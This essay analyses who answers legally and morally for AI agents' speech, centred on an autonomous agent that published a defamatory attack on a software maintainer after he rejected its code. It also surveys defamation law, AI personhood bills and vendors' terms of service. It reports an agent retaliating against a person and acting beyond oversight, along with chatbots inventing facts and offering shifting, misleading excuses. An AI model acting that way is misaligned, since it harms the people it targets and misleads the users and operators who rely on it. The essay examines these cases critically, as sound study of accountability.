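Much of the evidence for the 75 per cent figure counts against a human impostor but does little to show whether the operator gave an order. The 59-hour record, which The Shamblog sets out in its third post, shows that software was running but doesn't rule out that someone was instructing it. An operator can type "write something about this guy" in a few seconds, and the agent would then do the research and writing as fast as it would without the instruction. The operator's statement contains curly apostrophes, as if typed in a word processor, while the agent's posts have straight ones, but that only suggests that a model composed the attack, not that it did so without an order.

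The evidence that nobody ordered the attack is thinner. The personality file in the operator's statement matches most of the copy on the agent's blog, but the operator controlled both. A comment from the agent's account indicated that corrective guidance came only after the attack, but it also included the claim that the agent had deployed itself. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread, so money might have been a motive, although Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created it.

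Even so, the operator's version is the most likely. They had told the agent to reply without asking, so it didn't need an order, and they had little reason to expect that an argument over a tiny code change would attract attention. But nobody can question the operator, so odds of nearly four to one for their version over a hidden instruction may be a little too high.

Within the 75 per cent, Shambaugh considers two possibilities. Either the operator wrote a combative file, or the agent made its own file combative through repeated edits. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God" suggest that a person wrote those lines, while others read as if a model wrote them. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

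### A position with nobody behind it

OpenClaw issued the commands that uploaded the post about Shambaugh's refusal, and GitHub's servers displayed it. A model generated the words, though nobody has said which company's. The operator helped write the post through the personality file, and so did OpenClaw's developers through the default text they supplied.

It is much harder to say whose position the words expressed. The "I" in the post refers to what Goffman called a figure, in this case a character for whom a model wrote the charge that Shambaugh was prejudiced against AI. *About MJ Rathbun* describes the character as "a scientific programmer with a profound expertise" in several languages. One reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. Those who looked for a company or owner behind the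 character found none. The post ends with "I know where I stand", but no person is known to have held the position it expressed.

The operator neither endorsed the post's accusations nor withdrew them. In saying "You should act more professional", the operator criticised the post's manner but did not address its claims. If the operator did order the attack, they would be its principal, speaking through the agent while hiding their role. A reader signing as Évelyne, who mentions Goffman, suspected something similar. She thought the operator was playing Rathbun as a character and had taken the rejection personally.

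On the likeliest account, there was no principal behind the attack, so the hypothesis that the principal answers for an agent's words does not identify anyone responsible. The operator gave an anonymous explanation and a conditional apology ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize"). Shambaugh corrected the record himself, in a post he spent hours drafting on the day of the attack, and nobody compensated him.

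Shambaugh had a useful comparison that same week, when the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to him quotations that an AI tool had invented. The words were presented as his, but Ars Technica had published them. It withdrew the article and admitted the error in a statement, and the reporter apologised by name. More than 1,300 readers commented on the statement, and they knew whom to blame. Publishing under a recognisable name was enough to produce a correction within days, without a lawyer.

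### What a claim against the operator would have to prove

Shambaugh and The Decoder both call the post defamatory, but a court would first look for a false statement of fact. The passages Shambaugh quotes are mostly guesses about his motives. American courts usually treat such guesses as opinion if readers can see the facts behind them, and "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is an insult that nobody could prove false. The claim that he rejected the code because an AI agent wrote it is close to the truth, though the post left out why he had reserved the task for humans. A lawsuit would therefore depend on the invented details and whether they were damaging.

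Shambaugh probably isn't a public figure for this purpose. The attack made him well known, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that people accused of defamation can't rely on publicity they created themselves. If so, he would have to prove only negligence, and his evidence would be better than Walters's was against OpenAI. The operator gave software the power to publish, told it not to ask for permission, and read nothing before it was published. Requiring approval for any post that named a person would have taken the operator almost no effort.

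The operator's best reply would be that nobody could have foreseen this, and Shambaugh himself calls the incident the first of its kind. That is a fair defense of the agent's retaliation over rejected code, but a less persuasive one for the falsehoods it published, since everybody who followed AI in early 2026 knew that models invent facts. Anyone who sets up a similar agent now has the Rathbun case as a warning.

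The operator's conduct in the days after the attack is harder to excuse. By then the agent had told the operator that people were objecting to its post, and Starbuck's case against Google rests on the same kind of notice. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, people are liable for defamatory material that they know is displayed on their property and unreasonably refuse to remove. Judges developed that rule for things like graffiti on a tavern wall, and a court would have to extend it to a blog that an agent writes. Shambaugh would also have to show that the operator knew what the post contained.

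Any damages would probably be small. A private person who sues over a matter of public concern must prove actual injury, unless he can show actual malice. Shambaugh says his quick reply has worked so far. The actual-malice standard looks secure for now, since Techdirt's *actual malice* page reports that the Supreme Court declined a case brought to overturn it in the summer of 2026.

The agent's log would not help Shambaugh much in proving actual malice. A human who wrote "Counterattack" and "Research is weaponizable" would be showing hostility rather than doubt about the truth, and the operator didn't write those words. Robby Starbuck has tried to prove Google's state of mind partly from its AI's output, a theory that Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls "sensational". That theory would help Shambaugh even less, because nothing in the log suggests that the accusations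 were false.

He could also sue for ordinary negligence without claiming defamation, but American courts seldom allow that when the only harm is hurt feelings or lost income. Judges also tend to apply the limits on defamation claims to any claim about harmful words.

Shambaugh could also rely on employer's liability, which wouldn't require proof that the operator was careless, if a court is willing to reason by analogy. Under employer's liability, a rebuke after the event doesn't excuse the employer, and the lack of any earlier warning is the main evidence of carelessness. A comment from the agent's account had this backwards, saying that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards bears less responsibility than one who "preaches restraint beforehand". According to the same comment, an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But the operator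 could have deleted the post, taken away the agent's GitHub access or switched the agent off, and eventually did stop it.

### Reaching anyone else

The companies whose models the operator used are hard to hold responsible because nobody knows which model wrote the post, though the operator's logs might show it. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their own websites, so if a model from either company wrote it, he could ask why its safeguards failed. The company would answer that it saw a fragment of a conversation shaped by somebody else's personality file. The post could also have come from an open-weight model running on a rented server, in which case the model's developer saw nothing. As with Google's AI Overviews, nobody has settled whether Section 230 would protect the developer.

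OpenClaw's developers supplied the software, including a default file that encouraged an agent to have opinions and rewrite its own personality. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, wrote that trying to make OpenClaw fully safe was "a lost cause". A claimant could argue that the developers knew of the danger and should have required approval before an agent published anything. But American product liability law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, not harm to reputations. The developers would also point out that the operator had chosen the agent's accounts and told it not to ask.

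GitHub has the clearest defence because it displayed text that others had supplied, which is the situation Section 230 covers. It could still have taken the post down voluntarily. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record.

### A person who can't be found and a person who doesn't exist

GitHub is more useful to Shambaugh as a source of information than as a defendant. He could sue an unnamed operator and ask a judge to order GitHub to hand over the account's email address and login records. Section 230 doesn't block such an order. But because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, and the insults in the post would make that hard to show. The records also might not identify the operator, who had given the agent separate accounts.

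Some of the evidence may also be gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator was deleting the agent's virtual machine and server. Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be shut down, but those machines probably held the operator's messages and earlier versions of the personality file, which could have shown whether anybody ordered the attack. If a court can find the person who destroyed evidence, it can penalise them if a lawsuit was foreseeable at the time.

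No lawsuit seems to have followed, and GitHub seems to have taken no public action. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as Incident 1373. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) was still linking to Shambaugh's post while asking whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment.

Shambaugh describes the agent as both "untraceable" and "unaccountable". Those are separate problems, and the main one here is that he doesn't know who the operator is. The operator is a person who set the agent up, gave it its instructions and could stop it at any time. If Shambaugh had their name, he could demand a correction or sue, and a court would have plenty to examine under ordinary negligence law.

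Shambaugh calls for rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners, make operators liable and require platforms to enforce these requirements. Tracing would have made the biggest difference here, since operators are probably liable already and websites' terms commonly hold account owners responsible. But an operator whose name is public may face thousands of angry strangers. Shambaugh had found clues to this operator's location and kept them to himself to avoid a "witch hunt". A platform could verify who owns an agent and reveal the name only under a court order, which would keep the operator answerable without exposing them to harassment.

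Tracing the agent to its operator would not help if nobody had been careless. Suppose an operator forbids posts about individuals, reads the agent's blog every evening and checks each change to its personality file. One night the agent publishes a false accusation anyway, and the operator deletes it the next morning. Shambaugh would know whom to contact, but a negligence claim would probably fail. The operator didn't choose the words, hold the view they expressed or neglect any reasonable precaution, and the model's developer might be able to show equal care. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and the model is the obvious remaining candidate to fill it.

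## Whether the model itself can answer

On the most likely account, no person held the view expressed in the post about Shambaugh. If a model could hold a position, it would be the post's principal as well as its author, and under the hypothesis it would be the party that answers for it. Philosophers discuss this ability by asking whether a model can assert anything. But to answer for an assertion, a model would also have to explain it, correct it, keep its word or pay.

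### What asserting requires

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Someone who reads a sentence aloud to test a microphone says it without asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives several reasons to think that chatbots might assert. Developers train them to give informative answers, so informing people is arguably what the answers are for. People also object when a chatbot invents a fact in reply to a question, but not when it invents one for a short story, so they seem to take the reply as a claim. And chatbots behave much as people do after making a claim, giving reasons for it, defending it and withdrawing it when someone shows that it is wrong.

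Critics reply that this behaviour lacks features that make human speech count as assertion. They argue that a speaker has to understand the words, and a system that learned only from text may not grasp what "red" means. A speaker must also be capable of belief and intention, which is why ants that happened to trace a true sentence in the sand would not have asserted it. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise what the speaker is trying to do, which takes some grasp of other minds.

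Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that without the right intentions a model's sentences have no literal meaning. Even if they are right, this has little bearing on who should answer for those sentences, because people evidently still understand them and act on them. Wolf River Electric, for example, says customers cancelled contracts after reading Google's summaries.

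Williams and Bayne reply that understanding, belief and intention come in degrees. They cite experiments in which researchers found patterns of activity inside two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted those patterns, the models treated false statements as true, which is roughly what one would expect of something like a belief. The evidence on understanding other minds was less favourable, but came from models that are now old. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", comparable in some respects to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today.

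Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models lack respect for their hearers, meaning a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation. He reasons that anyone who shows us this respect in a shared project is owed it in return. Since we don't owe it to language models, he concludes, they can't be showing it to us, and without it they can't pass on knowledge as human speakers do. The premise that we don't owe models this respect is close to what his opponents dispute. Respect is also a poor guide to who answers for a statement, since a car dealer who cares nothing for his customers is still bound by what he tells them.

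### The argument from sanctions

The argument that bears most directly on answering is in Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025). It can be set out like this:

1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it for getting things wrong.
2. They can sanction it only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
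3. Losing credibility is not bad for current language models, because they have no interests.
4. So current language models cannot assert.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the requirement about describing the world. They also think that training on human ratings may make some models sensitive to their own credibility. The answer then depends on whether anything can be bad for a model. To show why this matters, they imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but we would not say that it asserts the temperature.

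The third premise could become harder to defend. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) mentions research Anthropic published in April 2026 on emotion-like representations in its own model. The researchers say these representations drive the model's behaviour, but warn that this doesn't show the model feels anything. For now, there is little reason to think that a chatbot is worse off when people stop believing it.

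Williams and Bayne treat the mixed result as more evidence that chatbots are partial asserters. They say that losing credibility isn't really bad for young children either. That seems wrong, because a toddler is plainly worse off if nobody believes her when she says her ear hurts. Their comparison with children therefore fails on the condition that matters most for answering for what one says, which is that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

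When a chatbot loses credibility, somebody usually suffers. Customers who received a policy invented by Sam, Cursor's support bot, cancelled their subscriptions, and Anysphere, which could repair the bot, lost the income. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak*, distinguishes following the norms of conversation from owning a commitment and being accountable for it. He thinks models can do the first but not the second at all, and that confusing the two would help companies avoid answering for the harm their systems do.

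### Speaking through a proxy

If a model can't take a position of its own, perhaps someone else takes one through it. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. In 2013 Philip Nickel gave the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. In 2022 Mitchell Green and Jan Michel described a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department stands behind the system's notices in general, so each one expresses the department's position even if no officer has read it.

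This account describes Air Canada's chatbot well, but it fits an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT badly. If someone asks why octopuses have three hearts, the answer comes from no particular person, and OpenAI has not promised to stand behind everything ChatGPT says about octopuses. Nickel allowed for this when he wrote that responsibility for artificial speech may lie with "nobody at all". Green and Michel also wrote that such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them, but for a general-purpose chatbot that would commit the same engineers to contradictory claims in different conversations.

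Butlin and Viebahn raise a different difficulty, which Williams and Bayne adopt. The two kinds of human proxy correspond to Levinson's relayer and spokesperson. A relayer asserts nothing herself, while a spokesperson makes her own claims about what her principal thinks, and people can hold her to them. Arora's 2024 account treats chatbots as relayers, but it also counts talking clocks and thermometers as proxies, so it misses what is distinctive about software that composes its own answers. An AI agent has a spokesperson's freedom, but nobody can hold it to what it claims about its user.

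Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, accepts that a machine's output may be a proxy assertion when a human has authorised or adopted it. Helen had not adopted the offer to share the plumber's bill, because she hadn't seen it. She had authorised an email about the radiator. Whether that permission covered an offer of money is a question about the limits of authority, which agency law covers in far more detail than the philosophy of proxies does.

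### The learning elevator

In 2004 Andreas Matthias illustrated the idea of a responsibility gap with an imagined elevator that learns an office building's traffic patterns and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. We normally blame people only for what they could control or foresee. The manufacturer could do neither, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

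Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which we would normally hold someone responsible but no candidate fits. Shambaugh's main difficulty was a different one, that he didn't know who was responsible. His case would be a gap in Löhr's sense only if the operator had been careful.

An obvious reply is that somebody always chose to deploy the machine. Matthias himself conceded that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. Other critics, including Daniel Tigard, regard some of the standard examples as accidents for which nobody need be to blame. Philosophers have often cited the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber test car in 2018, as an example of a responsibility gap, but the car's safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three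 years of supervised probation.

The reply is right that a deployer chooses to take a risk. Anybody who lets a language model write to strangers knows that some of its sentences will be false, even if nobody can predict which. That is a good reason to make the deployer correct the false ones and perhaps pay for them. But it doesn't show that a careful deployer did anything wrong, which a negligence claim requires. So the choice to deploy makes a careful deployer answerable only where the law doesn't require fault, as when judges in Munich and Hamm ordered companies to stop repeating false statements.

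Löhr thinks speech creates its own responsibility gap, because a statement or promise is owed to the particular person who hears it. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that tells a user in Amsterdam a film starts at 8 pm, which is the time it starts in Hong Kong. The manual had warned that the assistant would need about a year to learn its owner's habits. He thinks the product isn't defective, so Amazon has nothing to answer for, but the user still reasonably expects someone to answer for the mistake. He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers to extend it.

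The example gives the manual too much weight. Amazon would have written it, and a company can't excuse false statements just by announcing that its product is still learning. The Hamm and Munich judges rejected a very similar argument, that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. Assistants also typically store notes about the user and add them to the input of a model that the company can alter, rather than retraining themselves on each user as Löhr supposes. This leaves the company with more control than Matthias's manufacturer had.

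Accepting that a chatbot doesn't speak in its own right is also less drastic than Löhr suggests. We would still have words for what it does, which he worries we would lose. We can say that Hamlet promised something without thinking that the actor is bound by the promise, because Hamlet is what Goffman called a figure. "Alexa said the film started at eight" can describe a figure in the same way. If the time was wrong, who has to answer for the mistake is a separate question.

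### An apology for a lost $130

Apologies are a good test of whether a model can answer for what it says, because a serious apology requires the speaker to explain what went wrong, admit it and undertake to put it right. In October 2024 someone told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost them $130. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) records the reply. Copilot said it was "really sorry to hear that", asked what the topic had been so that it could supply the correct information, and added that it wanted to help make things right, but it did not mention the $130.

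Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies with an ideal described by the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of the weightiest apologies. These include accepting blame for one's own wrong, regretting it unconditionally, and committing to reform and redress. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology and argue that a chatbot can't offer anything better, however well its wording fits the occasion.

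Part of the case against a chatbot answering for what it says rests on the claim that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which Williams and Bayne would dispute. Another objection is that many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, but this weakens as more products add memory. The argument about pretence is better. Treating a chatbot's answer as if someone had asserted it can be useful because it gives the user a claim about the world to check, while treating its apology as if someone had made it only gives the user something to imagine about the chatbot.

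The case that the model can't answer for what it says is strongest when it makes no claim about the machine's mind. Even if Copilot really was sorry, it had no $130 to give back, and nothing it said in that conversation could change how the model answered the next person. Microsoft could refund the money and change the model. If Microsoft gave Copilot a tool for issuing refunds, Copilot could send the money, but the money and the rules for paying it would still be Microsoft's. The apology would then carry some weight, as an apology on Microsoft's behalf.

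Some agents have the means to correct their own actions. The agent that attacked Shambaugh controlled its own blog, yet it left the attack online even after publishing a conciliatory post. Within a conversation, models withdraw claims quite readily. Magnus and colleagues describe a Llama model that told a user it couldn't provide links because of copyright, then admitted under pressure that it shouldn't have said so. It then gave a new explanation, that it had instructions not to give links, and the user had no way to tell whether this was any truer than the first.

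A chatbot that promises to do better is like one that promises a reminder it has no means of sending. The promise doesn't affect what the chatbot does later unless the system keeps a record that changes its behaviour. Magnus and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people prefer chatbot apologies with explanatory detail and signs of empathy. A company can therefore win back some trust without paying for anything. The researchers advise designers to make it clear who or what is responsible when a chatbot fails.

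### Laws against blaming the AI

California and Utah forbid defendants to escape liability by blaming the AI. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which AB 316 added, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

The rule removes an argument that hardly anyone had used. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reports that no defendant had ever succeeded with this argument. The committee's one example was Air Canada, and it quoted a news report that attributed the "separate legal entity" claim to the airline, although the phrase was Rivers's paraphrase. The committee adds that claimants must still prove every element of their case.

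An amendment of 2 September 2025 made the limits explicit. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). The final text therefore lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that "any other person or entity" shared the fault.

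That barely narrows the responsibility gap. In a California court, a careful operator couldn't defend himself by saying that his agent published a false accusation on its own. He could still argue, using much the same evidence, that he took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen the post. A developer, a deployer and a user could also blame one another, and a court could divide the damages among them, but none of them could plausibly assign a share to the model.

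Utah acted earlier but more narrowly. The first version of its law took effect on 1 May 2024, and the current one is section 13-77-102 in the Utah Code's chapter on generative AI. The section rules out the defence that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or was used to further the violation. This wording lets a court suppose that the model made a statement without deciding whether models can assert anything. But the section covers only statutes that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would apply to a shop whose chatbot deceives customers but not to the attack on Shambaugh.

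A newer Utah law, *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), does cover defamation. It provides that creating a statement with generative AI is no defence to libel or slander. Before suing, a claimant must send the publisher a written notice that identifies the content and explains why it is false and defamatory. A publisher who removes the content within ten days owes only actual damages.

| Provision | In force | What it covers | What a defendant can still argue |
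|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 1714.46 | 1 January 2026 | Claims that AI caused harm | Any other defence, including on causation, foreseeability and others' fault |
| Utah Code 13-77-102 | 1 May 2024, since renumbered | Breaches of state consumer-protection statutes | Whatever the particular statute allows |
| Utah Code 45-2-3.5 and 45-2-14 | 6 May 2026 | Libel and slander | Ordinary defences, with lower damages after prompt removal |

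The notice rule suits a blog post better than a chatbot. Shambaugh could have identified the page, though he would have struggled to serve notice on an operator he couldn't name. Someone in Starbuck's position can describe an answer a chatbot gave to a stranger, but there may be no page to take down, and the law doesn't define what removing the content would mean.

### Making the AI a legal person

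Both states took for granted that an AI system can't be a defendant. Legislators could change that, since legal personality is only the capacity to hold rights and duties, and companies have it without having minds. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status.

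American states have moved the other way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that bar legal personality for AI, declare that it can't be conscious, or contain related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in AI, land, weather or plants. The Regulatory Review explains that some of these bills were a response to campaigns for the rights of nature. In Washington State, a bill that covered AI among other things followed a local vote to give a river legal rights.

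Many sponsors of bans on AI personhood also want to stop companies from blaming their software to escape liability. The sponsor of Ohio's bill, Thaddeus Claggett, told Route Fifty (2025) that courts should say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". But a ban alone does little to achieve this, because no company can currently shift its liability to a program that isn't a person. Ohio's bill would also make an AI system's user or owner responsible for harm the system causes, even when someone had misused it, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. That could leave a private user responsible for a defect that only the developer could have found.

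The Regulatory Review objects that the personhood laws settle the question permanently, without an expiry date or any scientific review. This slightly overstates their permanence, since a later legislature can repeal them. In any case, consciousness doesn't matter for liability. Companies pay damages without being conscious, and consciousness would not enable a model with no money to pay them.

A claimant might benefit from being able to sue the AI itself. If the agent called MJ Rathbun were a legal person, Shambaugh could sue it without finding its operator, and it could be liable even if its operator had been careful. The survey of state bills mentions scholars who think corporate-style personality would also give AI agents an incentive to behave safely. An agent that owned money would have something to lose, which would partly supply the interests that Butlin and Viebahn found missing.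 Whether the prospect of losing money would change the agent's behaviour depends on how the developer trained it.

Another argument for AI personhood is based on what AI may become. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the California Law Review's online edition, points out that Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but recognise it in embryos, and that the argument from an embryo's potential might apply to AI too. The parallel is weak because a language model doesn't grow into its successor, which developers train as a new model.

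The main argument against legal personality is that it could create the shield the sponsors fear. A business could set up each of its agents as a separate person with very little money, and claimants could collect only what the agent had. It would also be unclear which thing was the person, because Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, and each model served many other users at the same time. A company has a registration number and directors whom a court can question. A public register could give agents a number and lead claimants to their operators without making the agents legal persons.

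### What could pay a judgment

A judgment against the agent MJ Rathbun would have been worth almost nothing, since it had only a virtual machine, a few accounts and a blog. The terms of one social network for AI agents once made the agents responsible for what they posted, which would leave an injured person with just as little to collect. An AI system could pay only if somebody gave it money or it earned its own. Any earnings would otherwise go to whoever runs the agent, so in practice that person would be funding the judgment.

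The size of the deposit would be hard to set. Moffatt won C$812.02, and a small deposit would cover a claim like that. Wolf River puts its damages for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. A deposit large enough to cover that would stop nearly everybody from running an agent, while one that an ordinary user could afford would pay Wolf River almost nothing.

Insurance deals with rare, large losses better because it spreads them across many policyholders. An insurer would want to know whether the agent can publish without approval, who reads its output and how quickly somebody can switch it off. Only the people who build and run the agent can answer those questions. The law could require them to buy insurance without deciding whether the agent is a legal person.

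## What the terms of service say

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment while the people who run them watch. Its early terms made each agent responsible for its own posts. On 10 March 2026, Meta announced that it was buying the site, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Moltbook issued new terms within days of the announcement.

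Moltbook's new terms give agents no legal rights and make users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday, which summarises a Business Insider report of 16 March. AINews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* notes that this includes omissions. The rule applies whatever the user intended, and AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes the phrases "solely responsible" and "whether they act autonomously or otherwise".

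The old rule could not have worked as a contract, because an agent can't agree to terms. At most it gave readers notice that Moltbook accepted no responsibility. The new rule binds a person, and Meta can start tracing that person through the X account users still need in order to register. However, an X account can be as anonymous as the GitHub account MJ Rathbun's operator set up.

Because the new terms make the user responsible for what an agent does "autonomously or otherwise", Meta also doesn't have to determine whether a human wrote a post. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had staged some of the site's most viral posts, including one in which an agent seemed to be recruiting others to invent a secret language. Shambaugh had to estimate the odds that a human wrote the attack on him. The terms are harsh on a user whose agent somebody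 else has hijacked.

### What users accept

The companies that build the models had already adopted much the same position. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover individuals outside Europe. They define a person's prompts and the model's replies as "Content" and make the user responsible for all of it, including making sure that it breaks no law. OpenAI transfers to the user whatever rights it has in the replies. Users must check replies before using or sharing them, and must accept that some will be wrong about real people.

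Read literally, this makes users responsible for what the model tells them. Riehl neither wanted nor believed ChatGPT's false accusation against Walters, yet under the current terms it would be his Content. The rule makes more sense if it concerns what users do with the output. If a journalist prints the accusation, OpenAI can fairly object to being held liable for that decision.

OpenAI states that ChatGPT may produce incorrect or offensive replies that don't represent OpenAI's views. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, include a similar warning. In Goffman's terms, both companies deny that they are the principal. That denial is reasonable for most of what a general-purpose chatbot produces, but it has little effect on a reader who sees only the words and the name above them.

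Another OpenAI rule forbids users to present output as human-generated when it isn't. Helen's email to her landlord, Mr Hobbs, comes close to breaking it, because a model wrote the email and it ends "Kind regards, Helen". But OpenAI sells agents that send messages for people, so it can hardly mean to ban every such email. The rule is presumably meant to prevent deception, and it is unclear whether Mr Hobbs would count as deceived.

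Anthropic's terms have a separate category, "Actions", for steps Claude takes on a user's behalf, such as operating software. The user is responsible for all of them and must promise that telling Claude to act will not break the law. Anthropic warns that actions may not turn out as the user intended, and tells users not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. That advice suits a summary much better than an email, because Mr Hobbs has probably read what Helen's assistant offered him by the time she confirms it.

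These terms apply to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they use those plans to access Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work. The Irish subsidiary's version, also effective 8 October 2025, has the same rule that users are responsible for all actions.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most over indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses. Anthropic requires one from every consumer. If a Claude user's agent published a false accusation and the victim sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the user to pay its lawyers and any damages, and could insist on running the defence itself. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from users that are businesses or organisations. Google's general terms of 22 May 2024 also require one only from business users. Google claims no ownership of what people generate. Anthropic seems unlikely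 to pursue a private customer for a large sum, so it is odd that the clause covers them.

Both companies also cap their liability. OpenAI's cap is the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's is the greater of $100 and six months' payments. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and only after showing that the company was liable.

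### What businesses accept

A business that builds on a model gets better terms, but only for intellectual property claims. OpenAI's business agreement of 1 May 2025 makes the customer the owner of the output, and solely responsible for how it is used and for checking that it is accurate. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, add that OpenAI will indemnify the customer if a third party claims that the output infringes that party's intellectual property.

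The exceptions are broad. OpenAI doesn't pay if the customer should have known the output was likely to infringe, switched off a safety or citation feature, altered the output, or had no right to use the material it put in. The promise also excludes test versions of products, synthetic voices that customers create from text prompts, and most trademark claims over output used in trade.

Google offered its cloud customers a similar indemnity in October 2023, and Anthropic followed for commercial customers in January 2024. Under its Llama API terms, Meta covers paying developers for infringing output they have not modified, and developers cover Meta for claims about their own apps and content, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas records the terms as last updated on 11 May 2026.

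Nobody promises to cover a false statement about a customer's prices or a stranger's criminal record. It makes sense to treat infringement differently because the developer chooses the training data and customers can't inspect it, so they have no good way to avoid copying something in it. Mistakes about a company's own services depend more on the instructions and documents the company supplies.

That reasoning works for a promised callback that the chatbot has no tool to arrange, but it is weaker for pure invention, such as the specialist titles from Aesthetify's chatbot. If that chatbot had run on OpenAI's model under terms like these, Aesthetify could not have passed its costs to OpenAI, because the claim had nothing to do with intellectual property. If the consumer association had sued OpenAI as well, Aesthetify might even have had to cover OpenAI's costs. An earlier, undated version of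 OpenAI's *Business Terms* required customers to cover OpenAI for third-party claims related to the applications they had built.

The same approach applies to amateurs. Anyone can make and share a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT. Between OpenAI and the builder, the terms make the builder solely responsible for any output "based on" the builder's instructions and settings. Nearly everything written by a GPT with three lines of instructions still comes from OpenAI's training, and the clause gives no way to separate the builder's contribution from OpenAI's.

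| | OpenAI, individuals (1 January 2026) | OpenAI, businesses (1 May 2025) | Anthropic, individuals (8 October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the output | User | Customer | User, if they follow the terms |
| Must check it | User | Customer | User |
| Answers for the agent's acts | User (service terms, 13 November 2026) | Customer (service terms, 13 November 2026) | User |
| Covers the other's legal losses | User, only if a business | OpenAI for some infringement claims; customer for its own applications in the earlier version | User |

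### Agents that write and buy

OpenAI's service terms include a section on its personal agents, called Dots, which ConductAtlas dates to 30 September 2026. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give a Dot, and are responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on their behalf. They must set clear limits and review its actions and communications, with oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. They are also responsible for its purchases, and must promptly contact their bank or payment provider if something goes wrong with one.

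OpenAI doesn't specify whether the user should review a message before or after the Dot sends it. A user who reviews it beforehand is in roughly the position of a lawyer who reads a brief before filing it. If the user reviews it afterwards, they can correct a mistake, but someone else may already have relied on the message.

The meaning of "on your behalf" could also be disputed. Rathbun's operator had set the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, and could argue that its attack on a volunteer was not on the operator's behalf. A court might answer that replying to comments was part of the job, much as it would in a case about an employee. OpenAI's wording allows the operator's argument, but Moltbook's leaves almost no room for it.

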